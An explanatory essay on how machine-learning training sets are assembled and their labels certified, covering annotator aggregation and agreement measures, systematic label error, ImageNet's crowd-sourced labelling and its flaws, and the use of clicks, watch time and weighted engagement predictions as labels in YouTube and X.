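# How training data is selected and certified, and the values built into labelled datasets

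## How a training set is made, and where choices enter it

Machine learning is the practice of building computer programs from examples instead of writing their rules by hand. In supervised learning, its most common form, each example comes with a label, which is the answer the program should learn to give. A photograph might be labelled "cat", a patient's record with a diagnosis, and a comment as offensive or not. A collection of labelled examples is a training set. Somebody has to choose which examples to include, and a person or an automated process has to certify the labels. Much of what the finished program does depends on those two choices.

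### Learning from labelled examples

Hardt and Recht (2021) introduce prediction in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* by guessing the sex of abalone, a type of sea snail, from the number of rings on the shell. For each number of rings, they count the males and females and predict the more common sex, which is male up to eight rings and female from nine. The guess is often wrong because the counts are close, but no other rule that uses only rings makes fewer mistakes on those snails.

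Counting stops working when the input is a photograph or a paragraph, since hardly any two are alike. Supervised learning replaces it with a search. Write an example as a pair (x, y), where x is what the program receives and y is the label. A model is a function f that turns x into a prediction, and a loss function puts a number on how bad the prediction f(x) is when the label is y. Training means looking, among all the functions that a given kind of model can express, for one that makes the average loss over the n examples as small as possible:

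$$R_S[f] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The training set already has labels, so nobody needs a model to predict them. The hope is that the model will also do well on new examples, which is called generalisation. The theory behind this hope assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Hardt and Recht set aside the problem of getting a fair sample, but warn of its pitfalls. In a survey of voters, for instance, some people can't be reached and others decline to respond.

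For models that output probabilities the usual loss is log loss, also known as cross-entropy. If the model gives probability q to the label that an example carries, the loss is −log q: zero when q is 1, and larger without limit as q approaches 0. Now suppose the training set holds many comments so alike that the model cannot tell them apart, and a share p of them carry the label "offensive". The model has to give them all the same probability q of being offensive, so its average loss on them is

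$$L(q) = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is zero where p/q = (1−p)/(1−q), which happens only at q = p. If p = 0.6, an output of 0.6 gives an average loss of 0.673 (with natural logarithms), compared with 0.693 for an output of 0.5 and 1.848 for 0.99. The average for 0.99 is so high because the loss is large on the 40 per cent of comments with the opposite label. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of predicted probabilities, gives a three-class example in which the true shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and only the prediction (0.8, 0.2, 0) reaches the lowest expected loss. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, training with log loss therefore yields an estimate of P(label | example), the share of each label among examples of that kind.

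That share describes the examples somebody selected and may not hold for comments in general. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, regard the "true distribution" of data as an ill-defined idea with no practical use outside simulations. A training run has only the dataset in hand, and the average loss on that dataset serves as a prediction of the loss on future data. If a website builds its training set from comments that users had reported, the model learns how often reported comments are offensive, and its probabilities will probably be too high for ordinary comments.

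### Where labels come from, and what certifies them

Labels come mainly from two sources. Many are records of past choices, such as clicks, purchases, diagnoses or loan decisions. These cost little to collect because people had already made the choices for their own reasons, and those reasons affect the data. Clicks provide evidence about the items on the screen but almost none about items that weren't shown, though engineers can partly correct for this. Other labels are created at the request of a designer, who writes a rule, perhaps a page of instructions on what counts as offensive, for annotators to apply to each item.

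In a language model's pretraining, the label is the next word in the text, so people don't have to add labels, and nearly all of the choice lies in selecting the text. Human judgement about answers enters later, often through a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would choose.

Certification is the step at which an example, or its label, is accepted as fit to learn from. This can happen through a vote, a panel of experts, a click, another model's score or a legal check. Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, gives the example of WIDER FACE, a face-detection dataset of 32,203 images. One annotator drew a box around each face and two others checked the boxes. The boxes then became ground truth, the field's name for labels treated as correct in training and testing, whatever their source. Certification by click is easy to miss because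 the user's choice is logged as the right answer as soon as the user makes it.

Jaton, who studies computer scientists at work, divides the making of ground truth into three stages he calls problematization (defining the problem), databasing (assembling the data) and labeling (attaching the answers).

Defining the problem includes choosing the target variable, the quantity that the system will predict. Hardt and Recht imagine an employer who measures productivity by the hours a person will work over the next five years, and who can predict those hours perfectly. Hiring by this measure would still disadvantage applicants who are more likely to take the parental leave that the company offers. The disadvantage comes from the choice of target, not from labelling errors or missing data, so better labels and more records would not remove it.

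Assembling the data means collecting, cleaning and organising it, and each step can remove examples that nobody decided to exclude. The labellers may be domain experts, the computer scientists themselves or workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays by the piece for small tasks. Jaton found that the order of these stages varies. Some projects define the problem, gather data and then organise the labelling. Others start from the labelling facilities they can get and redefine the problem to suit, or derive both the problem and the labels from data already available, so the system's purpose depends partly on what is cheap to label.

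Jaton also makes a stronger claim, that a machine learning system without bias is a contradiction in terms. He cites the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that a program with no bias can do no better than look up the examples it has stored. Mitchell's argument applies only loosely to labels, because by bias he meant a preference among rules that fit the examples equally well, whereas labels are part of the examples. But Jaton's practical observation doesn't depend on Mitchell's argument. Asking the annotators a different question, or curating their answers differently, would still produce a different algorithm.

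### One comment and three rules

Suppose 100 annotators read the same comment, and 60 call it offensive while 40 do not. The people building the training set need a rule for combining those answers into something a model can learn from. This step is called aggregation, and the most common rule is majority vote.

| Rule | What enters the training set | What the model learns about this comment |
|---|---|---|
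| Majority vote | The comment once, with the label "offensive" | To push its output towards 1 |
| Keep every answer | 60 answers of "offensive", 40 of "not offensive" | To output 0.6 |
| Accept only 80% agreement | Nothing | Nothing directly; its output comes from other comments |

The three methods produce different systems. Suppose a website hides every comment that scores above 0.8. Under majority vote, the comment with a 60–40 split is hidden, because the model was trained to treat that split the same as a unanimous verdict. If every answer is kept, the comment stays up. Under the 80 per cent rule the result is hard to predict, because the model has seen only comments on which people largely agreed and has to extrapolate to one on which they did not. If the designers also apply that rule to the test set, the accuracy score leaves out contested comments and overstates how well the system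 handles the material that moderators argue about.

Few projects can pay for 100 opinions. Draw five annotators at random from a large crowd that splits 60–40, and the majority of the five will say "offensive" about 68 per cent of the time. In the other 32 per cent the same comment from the same crowd enters the training set as harmless. (More elaborate rules weight annotators by an estimate of how reliable each one is.)

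Experiments can partly show how much the choice of rule matters. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by many people. They measured log loss against the human vote shares, where lower is better. Majority vote gave 0.728 and training on the shares gave 0.510. Drawing one vote at random for each picture on every pass through the data gave 0.505, almost the same as training on the shares, and they prove that the expected loss on a randomly drawn vote equals the loss against the full shares. So a designer who keeps the 60 and the 40 as separate answers is training the model to output 0.6, whether or not they mean to. Accuracy differed little, at 85.7 per cent with majority vote and about 87 per cent with the other two methods.

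*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on three datasets in which people often disagree. Keeping the full distribution brought the model's probabilities closer to the annotators' on all three. The distance, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell by 32 per cent on difficult photographs, 16 per cent on the politeness of sentences and 13 per cent on whether one sentence follows from another. (The abstract gives 32 per cent as the average, but the three results average about 20.) Accuracy rose from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent on the last task and did not change detectably on the others.

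Both experiments measured success by closeness to the votes, which favours a method that trains on the votes. Singh and colleagues go further and argue that where people disagree for legitimate reasons, the distribution of their answers is the correct thing to learn. That seems right, but the vote count doesn't show whether the reasons are legitimate. If 15 of the 40 dissenters were clicking through without reading, 0.6 is a mixture of opinion and carelessness.

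### What agreement between annotators measures

Most dataset builders have only a few answers per item, and they defend their labels by reporting how often annotators agree. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends at least two annotators per item where possible, so that agreement can be measured. But raw agreement makes labels look more reliable than they are when one answer is rare. In the following example, two annotators, A and B, each read the same 100 comments and flag the offensive ones.

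| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| A does not flag | 7 | 76 | 83 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

They agree on 9 + 76 = 85 comments. But somebody who never flagged anything, and never read anything, would agree with B on 84. Cohen's kappa is a coefficient that allows for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept flagging at their own rate. By chance both would flag 0.17 × 0.16 = 0.027 of the comments and both would pass 0.83 × 0.84 = 0.697 of them, so chance agreement is 0.724. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the annotators actually filled:

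$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.724}{1 - 0.724} \approx 0.46$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The annotator who never flags a comment scores exactly 0, despite agreeing 84 per cent of the time. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If A and B had each flagged about half of the comments and still agreed on 85, kappa would be 0.70.

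On a widely used scale from 1977, a kappa of 0.46 counts as "moderate". The scale's bands are conventions, and Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) note in *Modernizing Ground Truth* that recommended minimums have ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. In education, their subject, a low kappa doesn't necessarily mean the labelling was bad. One expert may label a tutor's hint as useful support while another labels it as giving away the answer, and both labels can be defensible. If the team then discusses its disagreements until kappa passes the threshold, the data keeps only one of those readings.

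A high kappa shows only that annotators agree with each other, and they can agree on every item even if all their labels are wrong. It also doesn't show who the annotators are. Two people of the same age, schooling and nationality may agree that a comment is offensive because it plainly is, or because people like them take it that way. Adding annotators tends to lower agreement, but *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* warns against reading this as a loss of quality, since a small group often fails to cover the range of possible answers.

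### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Labels can contain two kinds of error, which respond very differently to more data. Random labelling error comes from tiredness, haste or a slip of the mouse. If each annotator independently mislabels one clear-cut comment in ten, a majority vote of five annotators mislabels fewer than one in a hundred. A model can do some of this averaging itself by pooling many similar comments. Its probabilities will stay slightly off, because annotators still flag a plainly harmless comment one time in ten, and a model trained with log loss therefore learns to give that flag a probability of 0.1. But the label it rates more likely will be the right one.

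A systematic assumption biases every label in the same direction. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a study that identifies "student engagement" with raising hands. Annotators can apply that definition flawlessly, with a kappa near 1, and still label every attentive pupil who sits quietly as not engaged. Labelling another ten thousand lessons under the same definition would repeat the mistake, and the model would learn it more precisely.

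As a sample grows, its average approaches the average of the distribution it came from. For a share p estimated from n independent votes, the typical error is √(p(1−p)/n), so with p = 0.6 it is about 0.05 for 100 votes and 0.005 for 10,000. This formula measures error only relative to the pool the voters came from. If 60 per cent of the pool call a comment offensive, and 85 per cent of the people it is aimed at would do so, then hiring more annotators from the pool brings the estimate closer to 0.60 but does not reduce the gap of 0.25 between the two groups. Closing that gap requires different annotators, or a different decision about whose answer the system should predict.

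### Four questions to ask of a training set

Where did the examples come from? What certified them or their labels, and what assumptions did that certification depend on? What did the trained system then do?

Many US jurisdictions use a score called COMPAS to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending when deciding on release before trial. Data on reoffending starts from people who have come to the attention of the police, and treats a new entry in their criminal record as proof that they reoffended. This assumes that the record reflects the crimes people commit. Hardt and Recht point out that crime "is only found where policing activity happens", and that police forces do not spread their attention evenly across racial groups. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high-risk label more often than white defendants who did not. Northpointe,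 the company that sells the score, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both analyses took recorded reoffending as ground truth, so neither could settle whether the record was a good label.

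## ImageNet: image labels confirmed by crowd workers

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, sorted under English nouns. A team of computer scientists including Jia Deng and Fei-Fei Li introduced it in 2009, and from 2010 ran an annual contest in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. From 2012 the contest used a fixed set of 1,000 categories, with 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images for measuring progress and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Researchers who mention ImageNet usually mean this smaller set. A neural network that a University of Toronto team trained on it in 2012 made neural networks central to the field again. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues note in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) that vision researchers still report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images more often than any other number.

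Labels on photographs seem more reliable than labels taken from criminal records because anyone can check them by looking at the picture. ImageNet's makers relied on this kind of check.

### From a noun to a labelled photograph

The categories came from WordNet, a database of English that groups nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a tree, so that "whippet" sits below "dog". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team found pictures for each set by sending its synonyms to several image search engines. Because a search engine returns at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, the team also added words from further up the tree ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Each picture was already labelled by the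 search that found it, so one returned for "whippet" could only be included in ImageNet as a whippet or left out.

Only about one in ten image search results was correct at the time, so the team hired workers on Mechanical Turk to filter them. Each worker saw the definition of one category, a link to the Wikipedia article and a grid of candidate pictures, and clicked on the pictures that contained the object. The team told workers to ignore clutter and any other objects in the scene. It asked them only whether a picture contained the object it had searched for, not what the picture showed. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) calls this the "contains" task.

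A picture entered the dataset if a convincing majority of workers voted for it, and the size of that majority varied by category. A few votes were enough for a cat, which most people recognise, but a Burmese cat might need five voters. To set the required majority, the team had at least ten workers vote on a sample of pictures from each category. From these votes they built a table that gave, for any pattern of yes and no votes, the probability that the picture was good. They then collected votes on each remaining picture until the probability passed a preset threshold. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, since more of the money goes to pictures that workers disagree about. But the procedure detects doubt only through disagreement, so if the workers agree on a mistake, it stops early and accepts the mistake.

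A separate group of people checked 80 categories of mammals and vehicles and found that, on average, 99.7 per cent of the accepted pictures were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues then checked 1,500 contest images by hand and found five errors, so about 99.7 per cent of those labels were also correct.

### Why a near miss could pass the vote

ImageNet's 1,000 categories include 24 breeds of terrier. Suppose a search for "Norfolk terrier" returns a picture of a Norwich terrier, which looks much the same to most people, and eight in ten untrained workers would accept either breed as a Norfolk. This error is systematic, so a thousand more votes would not remove the picture. The workers never saw the list of categories, so they could not know that a better label was available. Even a worker who spotted the mistake could only leave the picture unselected.

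Tsipras and colleagues measured how often this sort of confusion arises. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each category, and combined each image's official label with the top five predictions of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels per image. They then asked crowd workers, separately for each label, whether the image contained that object. A label's selection frequency is the share of workers who said yes. For nearly 40 per cent of the images, another label had a selection frequency at least as high as the official label's. Workers often accepted as many as ten labels for an image in which they saw a single object.

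When the researchers showed workers the plausible labels side by side and asked them to choose, the workers selected substantially fewer labels. These were also untrained crowd workers, so the question itself must cause much of the confusion. A worker asked only "is there a Norfolk terrier here?" tends to say yes to anything similar.

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that 797 validation images are identical, pixel for pixel, to a training image with a different label. Each photograph had turned up in searches for two different categories, and crowd workers had voted to confirm both labels.

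### Spiked helmets and search terms

Using the shorter lists of labels, Tsipras and colleagues asked annotators to pick one label for each distinct object in a picture and to say which object was the main one. They found that 2,156 pictures, more than a fifth of the sample, contained objects from at least two ImageNet categories. In 650 of those, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the official label.

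Models scored about ten percentage points lower on the pictures with several objects. Most of this gap was an artefact of scoring, because it almost vanished when the researchers accepted the label of any object in the picture. On the 650 disputed pictures, the models gave the official label far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random, even though people looking at the same pictures picked a different object.

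One of the categories is "pickelhaube", the spiked helmet of the old German army. A photograph of a man in a pickelhaube usually shows much more of his uniform than of the helmet, and "military uniform" is also a category. But most photographs showing both come from searches for "pickelhaube", because searches for military uniforms mostly return pictures without spiked helmets. If 95 of 100 such photographs in the training set came from the helmet search, a model trained with log loss will learn that share and output 0.95 for "pickelhaube", however small the helmet is.

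In effect, the model has learned to predict which search term found the picture. Tsipras and colleagues offer this only as the likely explanation, since they didn't retrain models to test it, but it follows fairly directly from how the labels were produced. Predicting the search term works well for scoring on ImageNet but may work badly in an application that has to identify a photograph's main subject.

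The same reasoning helps explain some pairs of categories that annotators could not tell apart. The models still did well on some of these pairs, probably because the search engines had returned clearly different pictures for each category. On other pairs, no model did much better than chance. The team's own materials sometimes added to the confusion. For example, workers received overlapping Wikipedia links for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer".

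### What is in the "tiger cat" category

ImageNet has separate categories for "tiger", "tiger cat" and "tabby". WordNet defines "tiger cat" as "a cat having a striped coat", and "tabby" as a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black. Kisel and colleagues had a model, OpenCLIP, choose among the 1,000 category names for each training image in these three categories. The model had learned from captioned pictures on the web and had not trained on ImageNet's labels.

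| OpenCLIP's prediction | Official label "tabby" | Official label "tiger cat" | Official label "tiger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 76.4% | 57.2% | 0.1% |
| Tiger cat | 8.5% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Tiger | 0% | 23.8% | 99.2% |
| Something else | 15.1% | 12.1% | 0.7% |

OpenCLIP makes mistakes, so a prediction that differs from the label doesn't prove the label wrong. Its estimate that 23.8 per cent of the "tiger cats" are tigers is probably close to the truth, though, because it correctly classified 99.2 per cent of the images labelled "tiger" and never classified a tabby as a tiger. The 57.2 per cent is harder to interpret because the two definitions overlap, and a striped house cat could reasonably fit either.

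The definition the workers saw described a cat with a striped coat, which fits a tiger, so they accepted pictures of tigers. Some of the other pictures show small wild cats from Central and South America, which is what many English speakers mean by "tiger cat". WordNet has a separate entry for those cats, but the workers didn't see it.

If each category has about 1,300 training images, roughly 310 tigers are labelled "tiger cat" and 1,290 are labelled "tiger". Unless the two groups differ visibly, a model trained with log loss should give "tiger cat" a probability of about 0.19 for a new photograph of a tiger. It would still classify the photograph as "tiger", so the error would not affect its accuracy on correctly labelled tigers. For house cats, the same calculation gives 0.43 for "tiger cat" and 0.57 for "tabby", which is not far from guessing.

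The labels are less accurate for categories that take expertise to tell apart. Kisel and colleagues had a specialist check the validation images for four members of the weasel family. The official label was right for 68 per cent of the images labelled as minks, 44 per cent of those labelled as weasels and 32 per cent of those labelled as polecats. Only one of the 50 images labelled as black-footed ferrets showed that species. Most of the rest showed domestic ferrets, which have no category of their own in ImageNet.

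Some categories also changed meaning between training and testing, because the team collected the validation images up to three years after the training images. The training images for "canoe" mainly show canoes, but the validation images all show kayaks. OpenCLIP got 48 per cent of these validation images right when the category was called "canoe", and 100 per cent when Kisel and colleagues renamed it "kayak".

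### How many labels are wrong

Several groups have tried to correct the validation set, but they disagree. Kisel and colleagues compared these efforts and found that 57.2 per cent of the images had been reviewed by more than one study, but only 33 per cent of the whole set had the same label in every study that reviewed them. Each group handled vague definitions differently. Where the studies agreed, they confirmed the official label nearly 94 per cent of the time, so the disputes are concentrated in the harder images.

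The most thorough attempt so far comes from the same laboratory, at the Czech Technical University in Prague. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators in person, grouped related categories so that the annotators could compare them, and showed them suggestions from models as they worked. They found that about 12 per cent of the official labels were wrong. Of the mislabelled images, 4,150 contain some ImageNet object but not the one on the label, and 1,886 contain no object from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of all the images should have more than one label.

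That last figure depends heavily on how closely annotators look. Earlier studies put the share of images with several labels between 11.0 and 21.6 per cent. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to mark every visible object, but some zoomed in on socks a few dozen pixels wide while others did not, so they settled on labelling objects that stand out at first sight. They also had to rewrite definitions and guidelines throughout the project. They point out that their annotators were all Europeans and mostly not experts on wildlife, so their labels aren't definitive.

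The original team found 0.3 per cent of labels wrong and the Prague group found 12 per cent, apparently because the original check used the same yes-or-no standard as the workers. If people who have never seen a black-footed ferret check pictures of ferrets one at a time, they will accept most of them and report very high precision. The team's figure probably measures how seldom ImageNet contains a picture that an ordinary person would reject on sight.

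### The agreement threshold and the test score

A designer can raise every model's score by requiring more crowd workers to agree on a picture's label before it enters the test, since the pictures that workers agree on less tend to be the ones that models get wrong. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection procedure and built three new test sets. For one of these, MatchedFrequency, they tried to match the selection frequencies of the original validation images, meaning the share of workers who selected each image as an example of its label. They then sorted the pictures into five bands by selection frequency and measured the accuracy of existing models in each. Accuracy depended strongly on the band in both the new set and the original.

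Matching two datasets on selection frequency is difficult because each picture's frequency is estimated from a small number of votes. A picture that 70 per cent of people would select gets eight or more votes out of ten about 38 per cent of the time. A threshold of eight therefore admits a fair number of pictures by luck, and fewer people would select these than their votes suggest.

The new set may also differ from the original in ways that selection frequency doesn't capture. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts the share of images with several valid labels at about 48 per cent in the new set and 16 per cent in the original. If so, models would lose points more often on the new set for naming an object other than the labelled one. An earlier study of 1,000 images found a much smaller difference, 34.4 per cent against 30.0, so it is unclear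 how much of the drop in accuracy this could explain.

To look for plain labelling errors in the replicated set, Volkov and colleagues took the images on which two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer contradicted the label. It did so for 4.7 per cent of these images in the relabelled ImageNet and 11.2 per cent in the replicated set. Assuming the two models are equally reliable on both sets, at least 436 of the 10,000 replicated images have the wrong label. Five other test sets built on ImageNet's categories also had higher rates of contradiction than the relabelled original.

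### Was it good enough for its purpose?

ImageNet's makers wanted a common test for comparing programs, far bigger than the leading contest before theirs, which had 20 categories. They knew that their pictures contained more than one object, so the contest originally let a program submit five guesses per picture. Five guesses are too generous when there is only one object, because four of them can be simply wrong. Wrong labels matter less in a test like this than in a field guide, because the test only needs to give the better program the better score.

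By that standard the dataset has done fairly well. Tsipras and colleagues showed models' answers to crowd workers and found that the higher a model's ImageNet accuracy, the more often workers accepted its answers. More frequent matches with the official labels explained only part of this increase, so the better models' "errors", meaning answers that differed from the official label, were also more reasonable. For the best models of 2020, workers were almost as likely to accept the model's answer as the official label.

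Model rankings have also changed little under corrected labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested 13 models on 31,250 images with both the old and the new labels. The top two places didn't change, and no model moved by more than two places.

Correcting the labels changed the gaps between models. With the original labels, GPT-4o, a general chat model that can read images, was 13.7 points behind EVA-02, the leading model trained on ImageNet. With corrected labels it was 7.7 points behind. All the multimodal language models gained between 6.0 and 10.8 points, while EVA-02 lost 0.1. The researchers counted any answer as correct when a picture had no valid label, which raises the scores of models that used to fail on such pictures. But the August relabelling by Volkov and colleagues leaves those pictures out and shows the same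 pattern, with scores changing by 5.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for EVA-02.

The most informative pictures are the 1,894 in the March study whose only valid label contradicts the official one. EVA-02, first overall, came twelfth out of 13 on these, with 26.8 per cent, and a multimodal language model scored best, with 39.0 per cent. One would expect this if models trained on ImageNet had learned its mistakes along with its categories. Some of the difference may come from the relabelling itself, since annotators saw a list of model predictions next to each picture and might have favoured them.

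The defence therefore works better for the contest's early years than for today. Programs then confused cats with cars, so a few per cent of mislabelled images, such as those of terriers, could not hide which program was ahead. Tsipras and colleagues warned as early as 2020 that untrained annotators could no longer tell whether a further gain meant better recognition or a closer fit to ImageNet's peculiarities.

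### Categories for people

Only three of the contest's 1,000 categories are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full ImageNet had 2,832 such categories, which it took from WordNet. They contained about 1.18 million pictures of real people, and some of the category names were slurs.

The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published a well-known critique of these categories. According to *Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020), Crawford and Paglen objected to insulting labels on photographs of real people. Their more basic objection, which removing the slurs would not answer, was that sorting people into kinds by their appearance revives physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces.

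*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports the ImageNet team's own review, with Deng, Li and Russakovsky among the co-authors. In 2009 the team had deleted categories whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "derogatory", but this missed many offensive categories. For the review, twelve graduate students from four countries read all 2,832 categories of people. They flagged a category as unsafe if it was offensive in itself or might offend when applied to the wrong person, as with "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". Crowd workers then rated each remaining category from 1 to 5 for how easily it called up a mental image. The team recommended training only on categories that scored at least 4.

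| Result of the review | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

"Hobbyist" scored 1.20 and "rock star" 4.86. Oddly, "daughter" got a perfect 5, presumably because many raters have a daughter or know one. The word applies to every woman, and nothing in a photograph shows the family relationship.

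Yang and colleagues point to two reasons why crowd workers confirmed labels for categories that can't be seen in a photograph. Workers tended to answer yes, and search engines returned stereotyped images. Nobody can reliably tell from a photograph whether a person is Bahamian, but a search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume, and workers who see the costume confirm the label, so the stereotype comes to define the category.

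A model can learn hard-to-picture categories quite well. The team trained a network on 143 of the safe categories, where blind guessing would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. It reached 63.8 per cent accuracy on the categories that were easy to picture and 53.0 per cent on those that were hard to picture. It scored 89 per cent on "ancient", defined as a person who lived in ancient times, because the search had returned many pictures of old artefacts and the workers had accepted them. That score shows only that the pictures resemble one another.

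Yang and colleagues concede that a "safe" category is only one whose name isn't offensive, and that inferring it from someone's looks may still be impossible or wrong. Crawford and Paglen's deeper objection therefore remains unanswered. Prabhu and Birhane add that the people in the pictures never consented to this use of their images. Cleaning up ImageNet also doesn't fix other datasets that drew on WordNet. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 unsafe categories still in Tencent ML-Images, a collection of 18 million pictures.

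Prabhu and Birhane also found slurs in 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails that researchers at MIT and New York University had published in 2008. Its makers, like ImageNet's, had run WordNet nouns through search engines, but they paid no one to check the results. ImageNet's check had not kept slurs out either, because workers judged only whether a picture fitted a category, not whether the category should exist. After press coverage of Prabhu and Birhane's paper in 2020, the makers of Tiny Images withdrew the dataset and asked other researchers to delete their copies. The photographs in CIFAR-10, which researchers still use for experiments on combining annotators' votes, came from Tiny Images and were given new labels.

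## Clicks and watch time: past user choices as labels

ImageNet's makers paid people to confirm its labels. Search engines and recommender systems (programs that pick videos, posts or products for each user) get their labels from people who aren't trying to label anything. The service logs what users click, watch, buy or scroll past, and researchers call this record implicit feedback. Engineers turn it into a training set by deciding which actions count as approval.

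*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) gives several reasons to prefer clicks to hired judges. Web search companies can afford expert judgements of which results are relevant, but hardly anyone can get them for a company intranet or a search through one person's files. A hired judge also has to guess what somebody meant by a query, while the person who typed it knows. Judges can't read every document, so they assess only the most promising ones, and researchers usually treat the rest as irrelevant.

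### From a log to a training set

Each time a service shows a user an item, it logs what engineers call an impression. The simplest rule labels impressions with a click as positive examples and the rest as negative. Items the service never showed the user produce no examples.

Many services use other rules. An online shop may count only purchases, since people click on plenty of things they don't buy. In search, engineers can compare results within one list. If a user skips the first two results and clicks the third, the engineers record a preference for the third over the first two. Joachims and colleagues say these preferences are fairly accurate but always contradict the order on the screen. A program that learns from them therefore tends to reverse the old ranking.

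YouTube's 2016 recommendation system is the best-known case of engineers choosing a different action as the label. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes two models, one that narrows the whole catalogue to a few hundred videos and another that ranks them. For the first model, a completed watch was a positive example. The engineers left out thumbs-up ratings and surveys, which were much scarcer. They included watches of videos embedded on other websites, because a system that learned only from its own recommendations would rarely surface anything new. They also took a fixed number of examples from each user, so they discarded much of the heaviest viewers' activity.

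For the ranking model they rejected clicks as the target variable. Ranking by clicks promotes clickbait, meaning videos whose title or picture attracts a click and which the viewer soon abandons. YouTube's engineers predicted watch time instead, with a small change to log loss. An impression without a click counts once, and an impression with a click counts in proportion to the time the user then watched. Suppose that the model can't tell N impressions apart, and that k of them led to clicks, with watch times T₁ to T_k. If the model gives them all the click probability q, its total loss is

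$$L(q) = -\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i\Big)\log q - (N-k)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k}$$

When clicks are rare, N − k is almost N, so the odds q/(1−q) are close to the average watch time per impression. For example, a clickbait video might get 20 clicks in 100 impressions, with half a minute of viewing per click, while a lecture gets 5 clicks in 100, with eight minutes per click. The clickbait's click rate is four times the lecture's. But the weighted model gives odds of 10/80, or 0.125, for the clickbait and 40/95, or 0.42, for the lecture, so the lecture ranks higher.

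This method did much better than predicting clicks when the engineers scored both by watch time, though that measure naturally favours it. They made the final decision on any model by running live experiments that compared clicks, watch time and other measures of engagement between groups of users. The engineers therefore used the same kinds of behaviour to label the data and to judge the system. Somebody can watch eight minutes of a lecture and regret it, and Covington and Adams acknowledge that they rarely observed whether viewers were satisfied.

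### The weights in X's feed

X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023, has published much of the code that ranks its "For You" feed. The ranking model predicts what a particular user would do with each post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty such predictions. The code multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

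$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(\text{user takes action } a)$$

Some predictions are amounts rather than probabilities, such as the number of seconds a user will spend on the post. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists most of the weights below, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds the weight for viewing time.

| Predicted action | Weight |
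|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Click "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

After the release, people worked out from these numbers that one report cancels 468 likes. X corrected them in a comment added to the code. The weights apply to one viewer's predicted probabilities, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so on a typical post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. The same correction applies to Antipov's headline about copied links. If a user has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 per cent chance of copying its link (both numbers invented), the like term adds 0.025 to the score and the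 copied-link term adds 0.020.

So the weights both make up for how rare an action is and reflect how much X wants it. An outsider can't separate the two without knowing the typical probabilities. For example, the weight on viewing time is tiny, but thirty predicted seconds add 0.12, as much as a 24 per cent chance of a like, unless the code rescales the predictions.

X also excludes some reports and blocks. According to Antipov, they affect ranking only if the post reached the user through the home feed. If people share a link to a post in a group chat and all report it, those reports shouldn't count in the same way.

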